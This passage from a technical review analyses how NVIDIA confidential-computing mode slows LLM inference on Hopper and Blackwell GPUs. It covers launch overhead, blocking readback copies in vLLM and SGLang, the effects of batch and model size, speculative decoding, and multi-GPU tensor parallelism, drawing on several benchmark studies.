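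A launch on the B200 takes 4.6 times as long with confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid describe this as a 3.5× increase because they divide the added time by the original time. On the B300, a launch in a series takes 3.5 times as long and a launch with a wait takes 3.9 times as long. Verma and Drean found smaller ratios on Hopper, about 2.0 and 2.6. The B200 and B300 times come from different test programs, so they don't show that the B300 is slower. Launches also take about twice as long once a Blackwell machine runs in multi-GPU mode.

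Asad and Grunseid conclude that synchronization, in which the CPU waits for the GPU to finish, takes no extra time, but their test timed a synchronization without a launch. On the B300, launching a function and waiting for its result added more than twice as much time as launching alone, so waiting for actual work probably does take extra time. The encrypted completion signal is one possible reason.

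Yang and colleagues found the same pattern on an H100, with launches up to 5.31 times slower. On average, the time between one launch and the next grew to 1.43 times normal, and the time a launched function waited before starting grew to 2.23 times normal. The functions themselves ran about as fast as before, unless they used memory that the driver moves between CPU and GPU on demand.

### How CUDA graphs reduce the cost

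A slow launch delays the answer only if the GPU runs out of queued work. If each function runs for 50 microseconds, the CPU can spend 16 microseconds launching the next one without leaving the GPU idle. Functions in decode are often much shorter, because each step processes only one token per request.

In eager mode, the CPU issues every launch separately instead of replaying a CUDA graph. Asad and Grunseid compared the two using a small program that imitates decode for eight requests in a 36-layer model. Each step launched 181 matrix multiplications, five per layer and one for the output, and then copied the result to the CPU. The program used no serving software, so nothing else on the CPU could slow it down.

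| Mode | CC off, per step | CC on, per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 |
| Whole step in one graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

The graph cut the time by 59% with CC mode on, but by only 5% with it off. The saving was small with CC mode off because the CPU could already issue launches faster than the GPU finished them.

Asad and Grunseid derive a simple rule from their measurements:

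extra time per step = number of launches × 12 microseconds.

The rule underestimates the delay in this test. It gives about 2.2 milliseconds for 181 launches, but the eager step took 3.7 milliseconds longer in CC mode, or about 20 microseconds per launch. Launching a real matrix multiplication may take longer than launching the simple function used in the timing test.

Production software rarely captures a whole step in one graph. vLLM normally uses piecewise graphs, which it splits at every attention layer, the part of the model that looks back at earlier tokens. The CPU therefore still issues many launches per step. Asad and Grunseid applied their rule to vLLM running Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on one B200 with eight requests at a time:

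- With CC mode off, vLLM produced 1,772 tokens per second. Each step produces eight tokens, so it took 8 / 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 milliseconds.
- With CC mode on, vLLM produced 1,179 tokens per second, or one step every 6.79 milliseconds.
- The difference is 2.28 milliseconds, which corresponds to about 185 launches at 12.3 microseconds each.

They say that a vLLM step has exactly 185 launches and that their test program therefore predicted the slowdown. However, they show no separate count, and they obtained 185 by dividing the slowdown by the time per launch, so the agreement is circular. Dividing by the 20 microseconds per launch from their own eager test would give about 110 launches. A total near 185 is plausible for a model with a few dozen layers, but the calculation does not show that launches caused the whole delay.

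Eager mode was much slower on both machines. vLLM produced 246 tokens per second with CC mode off and 127 with it on, so CC mode added about 30 milliseconds per step. Under the rule, roughly 2,500 launches would account for this. Verma and Drean also found that eager mode in vLLM raised the decode overhead by 25 to 35 percentage points over its level with CUDA graphs. CC mode therefore needs CUDA graphs to perform well, but some tools for studying a model's internals force eager mode.

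### Waiting for each token

After each decode step, the serving software must read back the tokens the model chose. Its scheduler, the part that decides which requests to process next, uses them to detect finished answers and prepare later steps. With CC mode off, the scheduler requests a copy of the tokens and continues immediately. It can then prepare the next step while the GPU is still computing the current one, a technique called overlap scheduling.

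This depends on asynchronous copying, in which the copy request returns before the copy is complete. PyTorch's *Pinned memory* (2026) explains that a copy from ordinary pageable memory blocks the program even when the programmer asks it not to, and only pinned memory allows the request to return early. However, Yin and Wang found that in CC mode, a supposedly non-blocking copy from the GPU into pinned memory blocked the CPU thread until the transfer finished.

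The readback is tiny, and a plain small copy takes only 30 to 40 microseconds. The large delay comes from when the scheduler has to wait. The copy cannot finish until the GPU has produced the tokens, so a blocked scheduler cannot do its other work during the computation. If the GPU needs a time *G* for a step and the CPU needs a time *C* to prepare the next one, a step takes roughly

- max(*G*, *C*) with overlap, and
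- *G* + *C* without it.

A small model on a fast GPU suffers most, because *C* is large compared with *G*.

Asad and Grunseid measured this effect in SGLang on one B200. They first ran Qwen3-8B on the standard release with overlap scheduling on. They also ran Nemotron-3-Super-120B, part of which carries a running state from one step to the next. SGLang turns off overlap scheduling for such models whether or not CC mode is on.

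| Model and setting | Loss at 16 requests | At 32 | At 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, overlap on | 34.4% | 34.6% | 38.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, overlap off | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.7% |

GPU activity supports the explanation. At 64 requests, Qwen3-8B kept the GPU busy 74% of the time with CC mode off and 57% with it on, and power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts.

The contrast between 39% and 2% exaggerates the effect of overlap because the models run at very different speeds. At 64 requests, CC mode added 2.80 milliseconds to each Qwen3-8B step, which normally took 5.48, and 0.36 milliseconds to each Nemotron step, which normally took 21.81. If it had added 2.80 milliseconds to each Nemotron step, throughput would have fallen by about 11%. The Nemotron baseline also ran without overlap, so the 2% doesn't include any speed the model had already lost by running that way.

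Asad and Grunseid put the remaining delay for Nemotron at about 11 microseconds of encryption set-up per step, but their own timings show 330 to 360 microseconds at every concurrency tested. This is still small, but it equals about 30 launches at 11 microseconds each, so something besides a single encrypted copy must contribute.

Moving the readback to a separate worker thread restores the overlap. The copy still blocks that thread, but the scheduler continues and waits for the tokens only when it needs them. In a before-and-after test on one GPU, this patch and related changes cut the time per output token in CC mode from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as with CC mode off. The same patches kept Qwen2.5-72B within 0.6% of normal speed with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 256. Across ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2%. The worst was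 6.5%, with prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024.

### When asynchronous scheduling becomes slower

vLLM's default form of overlap, called asynchronous scheduling, speeds up an ordinary B300 but slows down a confidential one. The reversal appears in Yin and Wang's full results for the 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-27B, with 128 requests at a time:

| Scheduling | CC off | CC on |
|---|---|---|
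| Asynchronous (default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| Synchronous | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

Asynchronous scheduling raised throughput by 9% with CC mode off and lowered it by 14% with CC mode on. Disabling asynchronous scheduling with the command-line option `--no-async-scheduling` recovered 554 of the 972 tokens per second lost to CC mode at the default settings, or 57%.

The lost overlap explains why asynchronous scheduling stops helping, but not why it becomes slower than synchronous scheduling. Yin and Wang attribute the extra delay to setting up separate streams and managing copies that compete for the same channel, but they did not measure this directly. Asynchronous scheduling had added about 4 milliseconds per token, and two patches that removed the extra streams saved only 0.5 to 0.7 milliseconds.

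The slowdown was also smaller in their other tests. In a later series on newly created virtual machines, asynchronous scheduling was 6% slower than synchronous at 128 requests and slightly faster at 512. On an H200, the two kinds of scheduling were nearly equal in CC mode, at 3,106 and 3,133 tokens per second, whereas asynchronous scheduling was 10% faster with CC mode off. There is therefore good evidence that asynchronous scheduling loses its usual benefit in CC mode on both GPU generations, but it is uncertain how much slower than synchronous scheduling it is on Blackwell, if at all.

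Yin and Wang also wrote a 30-line patch that moves vLLM's readback to a worker thread. Python normally lets only one thread run at a time, but a thread waiting inside a CUDA call gives up its turn, so the scheduler can continue. The table gives throughput on the B300 in tokens per second:

| Requests | CC on, default | CC on, synchronous | CC on, worker thread | CC off, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
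| 128 | 3,629 | 3,856 | 3,942 | 4,653 |
| 512 | 5,026 | 5,004 | 5,518 | 6,020 |

At 512 requests, the patch recovered 492 of the missing 994 tokens per second, which is half the gap. This brought throughput to 92% of the level with CC mode off. The figures therefore do not support the claim that the patch closes up to 92% of the gap. At 128 requests, the patch recovered 31% of the gap, and the command-line option alone recovered 22%, much less than the 57% in the earlier test.

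Yin and Wang call the worker-thread figure a qualified result because they could not repeat the test on the B300. A version for the H200 improved throughput in CC mode by 6 to 7%, which supports the method but not the size of the gain on the B300.

Synchronous scheduling helped less with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Throughput in CC mode rose from 3,981 to 4,296 tokens per second. Yin and Wang report a remaining loss of about 5%, apparently compared with an ordinary machine that also uses synchronous scheduling. The loss is 19% compared with an ordinary machine at default settings, which processes 5,282 tokens per second.

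### The dispute over vLLM's loss

The three companies agree that unmodified vLLM loses a lot of throughput in CC mode, but they give different reasons:

| | Asad and Grunseid | Yin and Wang | Verma and Drean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | B200 | B300 | B300 |
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
| Requests at a time | 8 | 128 | 8 |
| Throughput loss | 33% | 26% | 11–22% |
| Main explanation | Launches | Slow allocate-and-copy calls | Launches and blocking readback |

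Yin and Wang base their explanation on their profile of vLLM. In that profile, 1,138 calls that copied data from newly allocated pinned memory accounted for 1.545 of the 1.561 seconds that CC mode added to the run. vLLM made about six of these calls per step, so the run had about 190 steps, and each step took roughly 8 milliseconds longer. This is close to the increase in time per output token, from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds.

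The profile shows where the CPU spent the time, but not why. *Memory Allocation and Data Copy in CC Mode*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, includes a reply that suggests one possible reason, which is that a different driver takes over the encryption and copying when a program allocates pinned memory through CUDA. But pinned memory alone cannot explain the delay, because 260 other copies in the same profile, made through a helper function that uses pinned memory, took 18 microseconds with CC mode on or off.

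The patches that Yin and Wang tried also suggest that the copies themselves are not the main cause of the delay. Combining two of the small copies saved 1.0 millisecond per token. Reusing the same pinned memory added 0.7 milliseconds. Only changing the scheduling made a large difference. The slow calls were probably waiting for the GPU to finish the previous step, as a blocked readback does. If so, the effect Yin and Wang describe is closely related to the one Verma and Drean describe, because in both a copy that should return immediately holds up the scheduler.

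Yin and Wang give three reasons for ruling out launches, of unequal value:

- The chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications ran at normal speed, but from a single graph, so it could not reveal a delay for each launch.
- Eager mode slowed vLLM equally with CC mode on and off. They give no figures, and both other teams found that eager mode made the loss from CC mode worse.
- Capturing the whole decode step in one graph gave slightly worse results than piecewise graphs. This is better evidence, because removing most launches should have helped if they had caused the delay.

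The synchronous test is stronger evidence than any of these. With asynchronous scheduling off, CC mode added 0.36 milliseconds to each step, equivalent to 20 or 30 launches. vLLM must have issued more launches than that, so most of the launch overhead probably overlapped with GPU computation. With 128 requests and a 27-billion-parameter model, a step lasted over 20 milliseconds, so the CPU had plenty of time to queue launches in advance.

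Asad and Grunseid used a smaller model and only eight requests, so each step lasted 4.5 milliseconds and could hide much less delay. Launches may well matter more there. However, they did not test vLLM with asynchronous scheduling off, so blocking copies could have caused some or all of their 2.28-millisecond delay. They attribute the entire delay to launches in one part of the paper, but elsewhere describe the same vLLM result as typical of software that lacks the readback patch.

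Batch size and model size can explain much of the disagreement. The difference between a B200 and a B300 probably explains little, because the two GPUs are closely related and launches and copies slow down on both. The choice of engine probably explains little too, since all three teams tested vLLM, although not always the same version. The evidence suggests that blocking copies are the main cause of vLLM's loss at high concurrency. The share of the loss due to launches at low concurrency is unknown.

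One experiment could settle whether launches or blocking copies cause the loss. A tester would run the same model on one machine at 1, 8, 32 and 128 requests, with CC mode on and off. At each level, the tester would try both piecewise and full graphs with synchronous scheduling, asynchronous scheduling and a worker-thread readback. Full graphs should reduce the loss under every form of scheduling if launches cause it, and the worker thread should reduce it with either kind of graph if blocking copies do. The tester should also count the launches per step in a separate profile with CC mode off, when NVIDIA's profiling tools work normally.

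The individual call durations in the existing B300 profile could also help, because Yin and Wang published only the average for the slow calls, 1.389 milliseconds. If one call in each step took about 8 milliseconds and the other five returned quickly, the long call was probably waiting for the GPU. If all six took about 1.4 milliseconds, the copies themselves were slow.

### Fixes and their status

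Engineers have developed several changes that make serving software CC-aware, meaning that it avoids the operations that CC mode slows down:

- **A worker thread for the readback** keeps the scheduler from blocking.
- **Pageable memory for small copies** avoids the slow pinned route.
- **A different clock for the autotuner**, which picks the fastest version of each function, replaces the unreliable CUDA timers.
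- **CUDA graphs for prefill** reduce the number of launches while the model reads the prompt.

Prefill graphs seem to help equally with CC mode on or off. When Asad and Grunseid added them for Nemotron at 16 requests, the average time to first token fell by 703 milliseconds with CC mode off and by 734 with it on, a difference they consider within the noise.

NVIDIA lists the worker thread, the new clock and the prefill graphs among its optimizations for CC mode. It says slow work submission often slows inference more than reduced copying bandwidth does. Its B300 benchmark used SGLang 0.5.12 with two pull requests (proposed source code changes), number 28251 for SGLang and number 3638 for FlashInfer, a library of GPU functions that SGLang uses.

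The table shows the latest documented status of the main changes, as of mid-2026:

| Change | SGLang | TensorRT-LLM | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker-thread readback | In patched builds; not in standard release 0.5.13 | In version 1.3.0rc18 | Experimental patches |
| Pageable memory in CC mode | In the build that Asad and Grunseid patched | In use for some copies | Not documented |
| CC-safe autotuner clock | Through the FlashInfer pull request | Not documented | Not documented |

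TensorRT-LLM had made the most progress. Verma and Drean found that it handled readback on a worker thread, and they cite its pull request 11573 for the change from pinned to pageable memory. In February, Iovine (2026) proposed a related change to the code for speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them. The change replaced a fixed request for pinned memory with a call to `prefer_pinned()`, and a reviewer approved it.

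For SGLang, Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the worker thread was not yet standard in the released serving programs, although developers had begun to propose it. Those developers reported losses of 40 to 87% at high concurrency without it. For vLLM, Verma and Drean said their early changes had reduced the overhead for Gemma by 40% in some experiments. None of these works records a merge into a standard SGLang or vLLM release, so the status of these changes in late 2026 is unconfirmed. Evaluators using either program should check whether their release includes the worker thread, and those using vLLM should also try synchronous scheduling.

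The choice of engine alone does not reliably predict the performance loss. In Verma and Drean's tests, SGLang with NVIDIA's changes lost much less than vLLM. Park and Thans (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs*, found the opposite on machines with AMD and Intel processors. When they processed requests in bulk, vLLM lost 1 to 13% of its throughput, while SGLang lost 3 to 66% and often more than 20%. They also found that SGLang's combination of fixed graphs and extensive autotuning, which speeds up an ordinary machine, slowed down a confidential one. Park and Thans do not name a cause, but unreliable timers could explain this slowdown.

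## Effect of batch size, text length and model size on one GPU

On a single GPU, CC mode adds a delay to each decode step, whose length depends mainly on the serving software. The share of throughput lost depends on both this delay and how long the step would take without it. Larger batches, longer texts and larger models lengthen the step, which usually reduces the share lost. Faster GPUs and speculative decoding leave less work between delays, so they increase that share.

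### The dilution formula

If a step normally takes a time *t* and CC mode adds a time *c*, then

throughput loss = *c* / (*t* + *c*).

In the test of vLLM on a B200 with eight requests, a step normally took 4.51 milliseconds and CC mode added 2.28, which reduced throughput by 2.28 / 6.79, or 34%. Asad and Grunseid project that the extra time per step will shrink towards 15% of the normal step time at the batch sizes that production servers use. If CC mode still added 2.28 milliseconds, a 15% overhead would imply a normal step of about 15 milliseconds and a throughput loss of 2.28 / 17.28, or 13%.

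A larger batch makes each step longer because the GPU reads the shared weights for all the requests together but computes separately for each one. If the added time per step, *c*, stays constant, the percentage loss must therefore fall. The loss fell in this way for Nemotron-3-Super-120B on a B200, where CC mode added 0.33 milliseconds per step at 16 requests. If it added the same time at 32 and 64 requests, the losses would be 2.0% and 1.5%. The measured losses were 2.4% and 1.7%, and the differences are well within the noise.

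The prediction fails when *c* grows with the batch. Unpatched SGLang, which waits for each readback, shows this with Qwen3-8B. Dividing the number of requests by the throughput gives the average time per step, including a share of prefill:

| Requests | Normal step | Added by CC mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.18 ms | 2.19 ms | 34% |
| 32 | 4.62 ms | 2.44 ms | 35% |
| 64 | 5.75 ms | 3.66 ms | 39% |

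The normal step grew by 38% and the added time by 67%, so the loss rose. A likely reason is that the CPU needs longer to prepare a step for more requests, and a blocked scheduler cannot do that work while the GPU is computing.

Unpatched vLLM falls between these two cases. In Yin and Wang's B300 tests with Qwen3.6-27B, going from 128 to 512 requests lengthened the normal step from 27.5 to 85.0 milliseconds and the time added by confidential computing from 7.8 to 16.8 milliseconds. The loss fell from 22% to 17%, but it would have fallen to 8% if *c* were constant. Batching therefore helps unpatched software much less than the simple formula predicts, and sometimes not at all.

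### Early tests on Hopper

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) reported an early figure for Hopper, a loss below 7% for most typical queries. Several of them worked at Phala, and Yin later co-wrote the B300 study. They ran three models under vLLM 0.5.4 on one H100 and one H200, with prompts from a collection of ChatGPT conversations. They quantized the largest model to fit it on one GPU, storing each parameter in only four bits. The table shows throughput losses for one request at a time and for batches that vLLM filled automatically. A negative loss means the confidential machine was slightly faster.

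| Model | H100, one request | H100, full batches | H200, one request | H200, full batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| Phi-3-14B | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit | -0.1% | -0.4% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The two smaller models fit the formula. On the H100, CC mode added 0.56 milliseconds per token to the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.69 milliseconds to the 14-billion-parameter model, whose steps took almost twice as long as the 8-billion-parameter model's.

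The 70-billion-parameter result is weak evidence that large models avoid the overhead. The model produced only 2.5 tokens per second on the H100, or one every 403 milliseconds. The H100 could read the model's roughly 35 GB of weights from memory in about 9 milliseconds, so the 4-bit software must have been extremely slow. A delay of 0.69 milliseconds is negligible in a 403-millisecond step, but it would reduce throughput by 7% if the step took 9 milliseconds.

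Verma and Drean report a similar pattern on one H200, with a loss of 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 1% for Llama 3.3 70B. They do not give the batch size or the precision of the weights.

Text length made little difference in the 2024 tests. For the 8-billion-parameter model on the H100, the loss was 7.2% for conversations of up to 100 tokens and 6.7% for conversations of 501 to 1,500 tokens. At these lengths the KV cache is small compared with the weights, so longer text adds little time to each decode step.

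Academic groups also measured small losses on the H100. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, tested Llama 2 7B under vLLM 0.8.5 on rented machines and found a loss that fell from 7.5% to 4.4% as batches and prompts grew. They work at ETH Zurich and had support from Intel, which makes one of the CPU technologies they tested. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports added latency of just under 1% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with prompts of about 8,000 tokens.

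### Larger losses on Hopper in 2026

More recent tests on the same GPU generation found larger losses. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla's Anonym, compared ordinary and confidential machines on Google's cloud. The tests used Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

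In their first test, requests arrived at a fixed rate of 10 per second for Mistral and 5 per second for Qwen:

| Model | Tokens/s, CC off | Tokens/s, CC on | Throughput loss | Increase in time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1,459 | 1,239 | 15.0% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 994 | 820 | 17.5% | 27.8% |

Wang and colleagues give the throughput gaps as 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the confidential machine's speed instead of the ordinary one's.

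The increase in time to first token mostly reflects queueing. In a separate test, the ordinary server completed at most about 1.5 Mistral requests or 1.0 Qwen requests per second, far fewer than the fixed-rate test sent. Requests piled up, and Mistral's first token took 280 seconds on average even with CC mode off. If requests arrive at a rate λ and the server completes them at a lower rate μ, the average wait is proportional to 1/μ − 1/λ. The reported speeds and times imply answers of about 1,000 tokens, for which this formula predicts increases of 21% and 26%, close to the measured ones. Lower throughput explains nearly all of the extra delay, so the test is little help in measuring prefill itself.

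Park and Thans saw the same amplification when requests arrived over time. The increase in total response time was often twice the overhead for bulk processing. Evaluators who submit thousands of prompts and wait for the whole set should base their plans on the throughput loss.

In their second test, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress and started a new one whenever one finished. Mistral lost between 11% and 16% across the range, including 14% at 100 requests. Qwen reached its maximum earlier with CC mode on:

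| Qwen requests in progress | CC off, completed per second | CC on, completed per second | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 13% |
| 40 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 17% |
| 50 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 17% |

The gain from 32 to 40 requests on the ordinary machine was only 4%, but waiting times also suggest that the confidential machine saturated earlier. At 32 requests, the median time to first token was 2.9 seconds with CC mode off and 20.8 seconds with it on, so many requests were already queuing on the confidential machine.

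Limited GPU memory may be the reason. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen's weights would take about 61 GB of the H100's 80 GB, so even a small reservation by the driver would reduce the number of KV caches that fit. Wang and colleagues do not report the precision, the serving software or any profiling, so this is a guess.

The largest Hopper losses appear in *ENCLAVEX* (2026), by Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues at TU Dresden, the confidential-computing company Scontain and the cloud provider STACKIT. Their platform checks individual applications as well as the virtual machine. They found that CC mode slowed inference but the extra application checks did not. Running Llama-3.1-8B on an H200 with prompts and answers of 128 tokens each, they report a throughput overhead of 62.8% at batch size 1 and 35.0% at batch size 64.

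These percentages cannot be throughput losses. A 62.8% loss would increase the time per output token by 169%, but the measured increases ranged from 73.9% down to 35.2%. The difference in throughput was probably divided by the confidential machine's throughput, in which case the losses are about 39% and 26%.

For models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Hopper results therefore cover a wide range:

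| Source | GPU | Software | Requests at a time | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | vLLM 0.5.4 | 1 | 6.8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | vLLM 0.8.5 | Several batch sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Not named | 100 | 14% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | TensorRT-LLM 0.17 | 64 | About 26% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | TensorRT-LLM 0.17 | 1 | About 39% |

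Faster software explains part of the difference. Schambach and colleagues stored the weights in one byte per parameter and used TensorRT-LLM, an engine that NVIDIA optimizes for its own GPUs, so their normal step was probably much shorter than the 7.5 milliseconds that Zhu and colleagues measured for the same model on an H200. CC mode also added more time. Reading about 8 GB of weights takes an H200 at least 1.6 milliseconds, so a 73.9% increase is more than a millisecond, compared with 0.73 milliseconds in the 2024 test. Schambach and colleagues also used a much older version of TensorRT-LLM than 1.3.0rc18, in which Verma and Drean found the worker-thread readback.

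### Short and long texts on Blackwell

Verma and Drean's test of Gemma 4 31B on one B300 shows dilution by longer texts clearly. They used unmodified vLLM and kept eight requests in progress:

| Prompt and answer length | CC off | CC on | Loss | Normal step | Added by CC mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 and 128 tokens | 569 tokens/s | 444 tokens/s | 22% | 14.1 ms | 4.0 ms |
| 8,192 and 512 tokens | 272 tokens/s | 242 tokens/s | 11% | 29.4 ms | 3.6 ms |

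The last two columns are calculated from the throughput. The added time hardly changed while the average step doubled, so the loss halved. Much of the longer step was prefill, because the server processed 16 prompt tokens for every token it generated. Prefill gives the GPU a lot of arithmetic per launch, and NVIDIA recommends more work per launch to reduce the overhead of CC mode.

Longer prompts also reduce the overhead in time to first token. In Schambach and colleagues' tests, it fell from 38.3% for prompts of 32 tokens to 11.2% for prompts of 1,024.

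The loss can be large even with long prompts. Yin and Wang found that DeepSeek V4 Flash ran 1.56 to 1.69 times slower on a confidential B300, a loss of 36 to 41%, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. They give no breakdown of the delay. Serving software can split long prompts into pieces so that other requests don't have to wait, a method called chunked prefill. Park and Thans found that this increases the overhead, because each piece needs another round of encrypted communication.

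### Active and total parameters

In Yin and Wang's main comparison of workloads on one B300, confidential computing reduces throughput by 1.1% to 27.6%. The lowest loss is for GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model compared, but it reflects the test's request rate rather than the model's size. Requests arrived at a fixed 1.19 per second, which the server could handle easily with confidential computing on or off. This rate capped throughput in both modes and hid most of the slowdown, so the 1.1% figure understates the loss for an evaluator who keeps the GPU fully loaded.

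The other four models were running at full load. The step times below assume 128 requests at a time, which Yin and Wang state for some of their tests on these models but not for every row:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Normal step | Added by CC mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 38.8 ms | 5.8 ms | 13.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 54.3 ms | 9.0 ms | 14.2% |
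| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | About 3 billion | 24.2 ms | 7.9 ms | 24.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | About 4 billion | 22.9 ms | 8.8 ms | 27.6% |

The first two are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and the last two are mixture-of-experts models. All four have similar total sizes, but the mixture-of-experts models lost about twice as much throughput as the dense models.

CC mode added almost the same time per step to both Gemma models, but the mixture-of-experts model's normal step was less than half as long, so the added time slowed it by a larger percentage. Yin and Wang attribute the larger losses to extra small transfers between the CPU and GPU, but the step times suggest that these transfers made little difference, if the assumption about batch size holds.

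The total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the loss. The arithmetic for each token depends on the active parameters, the ones the model uses for that token, so a large mixture-of-experts model can behave like a small dense one. This also helps explain why Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more performance than Mistral-7B in Wang and colleagues' fixed-rate test, although they call Qwen the larger model. Qwen uses less than half as many parameters per token, and its normal interval between tokens was 20 milliseconds, compared with 35 for Mistral.

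Qwen3-30B-A3B behaves most like a small dense model when it handles few requests. In each layer, it sends a token to 8 of 128 experts, so a single request needs only a sixteenth of the expert weights. Different requests use different experts. If each expert were equally likely to be selected at random, a batch of 32 would use about 87% of them in each step, and the GPU would have to read almost the whole model from memory. The step would still need little arithmetic, but it would take longer than for a dense model with 3 billion parameters.

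A model's total size also determines whether it fits on one GPU and how much memory remains for the KV cache, which limits the batch size.

### Why faster GPUs lose a larger share

Yin and Wang found that CC mode reduced a workload's throughput by about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on a B300. The formula predicts such a difference even if CC mode adds the same time on both GPUs. With 128 requests, a step on the B300 took 25.2 milliseconds without CC mode, and CC mode added 9.1. The same 9.1 milliseconds would reduce throughput by 10% if the RTX Pro 6000's step took 82 milliseconds, or 3.2 times as long. That is plausible, because the B300 was 1.55 to 3.80 times faster in their other matched tests with CC mode on. But the comparison is not controlled, since the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM.

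Their H200 results suggest that a faster GPU is only part of the explanation. All the figures are for Qwen3.6-27B with vLLM's default scheduling, and the step times again assume 128 requests:

| GPU | CC off | CC on | Loss | Normal step | Added by CC mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 3,497 tokens/s | 3,106 tokens/s | 11% | 36.6 ms | 4.6 ms |
| B300 | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s | 21% | 28.3 ms | 7.7 ms |

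If CC mode had added only 4.6 milliseconds on the B300, the loss would have been 14%. The rest of the increase comes from the longer delay. Launches may contribute to this delay, since CC mode slows them by a larger factor on Blackwell than on Hopper. The tests also used different servers and possibly different vLLM versions.

The newer B300 lost a larger percentage of its speed to CC mode than the H200 did. With CC mode on, it was still 14% faster than the H200 in the same mode and slightly faster than the H200 with CC mode off. Whether it is also cheaper per token depends on rental prices.

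### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model or a few extra layers attached to the main model propose several tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass. If most of the guesses are right, one slow pass yields several tokens.

Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised the overhead of CC mode on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. They do not define the percentage, but most of their overheads are extra time per token. If this one is too, the throughput loss rose from 17–21% to about 41%. They attribute the increase to extra round trips between the CPU and GPU.

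Short draft passes involve little computation that could hide these delays. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, took 1.3 milliseconds per token under vLLM on a B300 with CC mode off, so six guesses took about 7.6 milliseconds. If the main model then needs 14 milliseconds to check them, and CC mode adds 2.28 milliseconds to each of the seven passes, the total rises by 74%, from 21.6 to 37.6 milliseconds. These numbers come from different models and GPUs, so the result is close to 70% partly by luck, but they show how the delay adds up over several short passes. Drafting layers attached to the main model are now the usual choice and need fewer passes.

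Yin and Wang also found a large slowdown for GLM-4.7-Flash, which has built-in drafting layers. CC mode made it 1.30 to 2.42 times slower on a B300, a 23 to 59% loss of speed. The worst case was a single request with heavy use of speculative decoding.

Speculative decoding can still be worthwhile on a confidential machine. If Verma and Drean's percentages measure extra time, speculative decoding speeds up a machine in CC mode whenever it would make an ordinary machine at least 1.4 times faster. Gains of that size are common with one request at a time, but they shrink in large batches, where the GPU has less spare capacity for checking guesses. An evaluator with thousands of prompts to run should therefore compare speeds with speculative decoding on and off. In its standard form, it does not change the probabilities of the model's answers, so turning it off should not affect the scores.

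## Links between GPUs in one server

GPUs that share one model exchange data over NVLink many times for every token they generate. This traffic avoids PCIe and the bounce buffer, but CC mode still slows it somewhat on both Hopper and Blackwell. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, the total throughput loss was about 3%.

### Why the GPUs have to exchange data

Tensor parallelism, the most common way to split a model, cuts every layer's weights into pieces and gives each GPU one piece. Each number that a layer produces is a sum of thousands of products, and a GPU can calculate only the products that involve its own weights. The GPUs therefore perform an all-reduce, in which they add up their partial sums and all receive the total. Each layer needs two all-reduces, one after the attention block and one after the feed-forward block. The next block cannot start until it has the totals, so any delay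 in an all-reduce holds up every GPU.

There are three other common methods:

- Expert parallelism puts different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. In each layer, the GPUs send every token's data to the experts chosen for it and then send the results back. Both are all-to-all exchanges, in which every GPU may send something different to every other.
- Data parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, its own copy of the model and its own requests. The copies exchange nothing during inference, although in training they have to combine their updates.
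- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers. Each GPU passes its results to the next one, and all of them stay busy only if several batches are in progress.

For a model with 60 layers on eight GPUs, one pass involves these exchanges:

| Method | Exchanges per pass | What the GPUs send |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 120 all-reduces | Partial sums for every token |
| Expert parallelism | 120 all-to-alls, if every layer has experts | Each token's data, to its experts and back |
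| Data parallelism | None | Nothing |
| Pipeline parallelism | 7 transfers | Each token's data, to the next GPU |

Asad and Grunseid's run with expert and data parallelism lost up to 11% of its performance in CC mode, although they write that pipeline, expert and data parallelism add essentially no overhead. They did not test pipeline parallelism.

### Protected PCIe on Hopper

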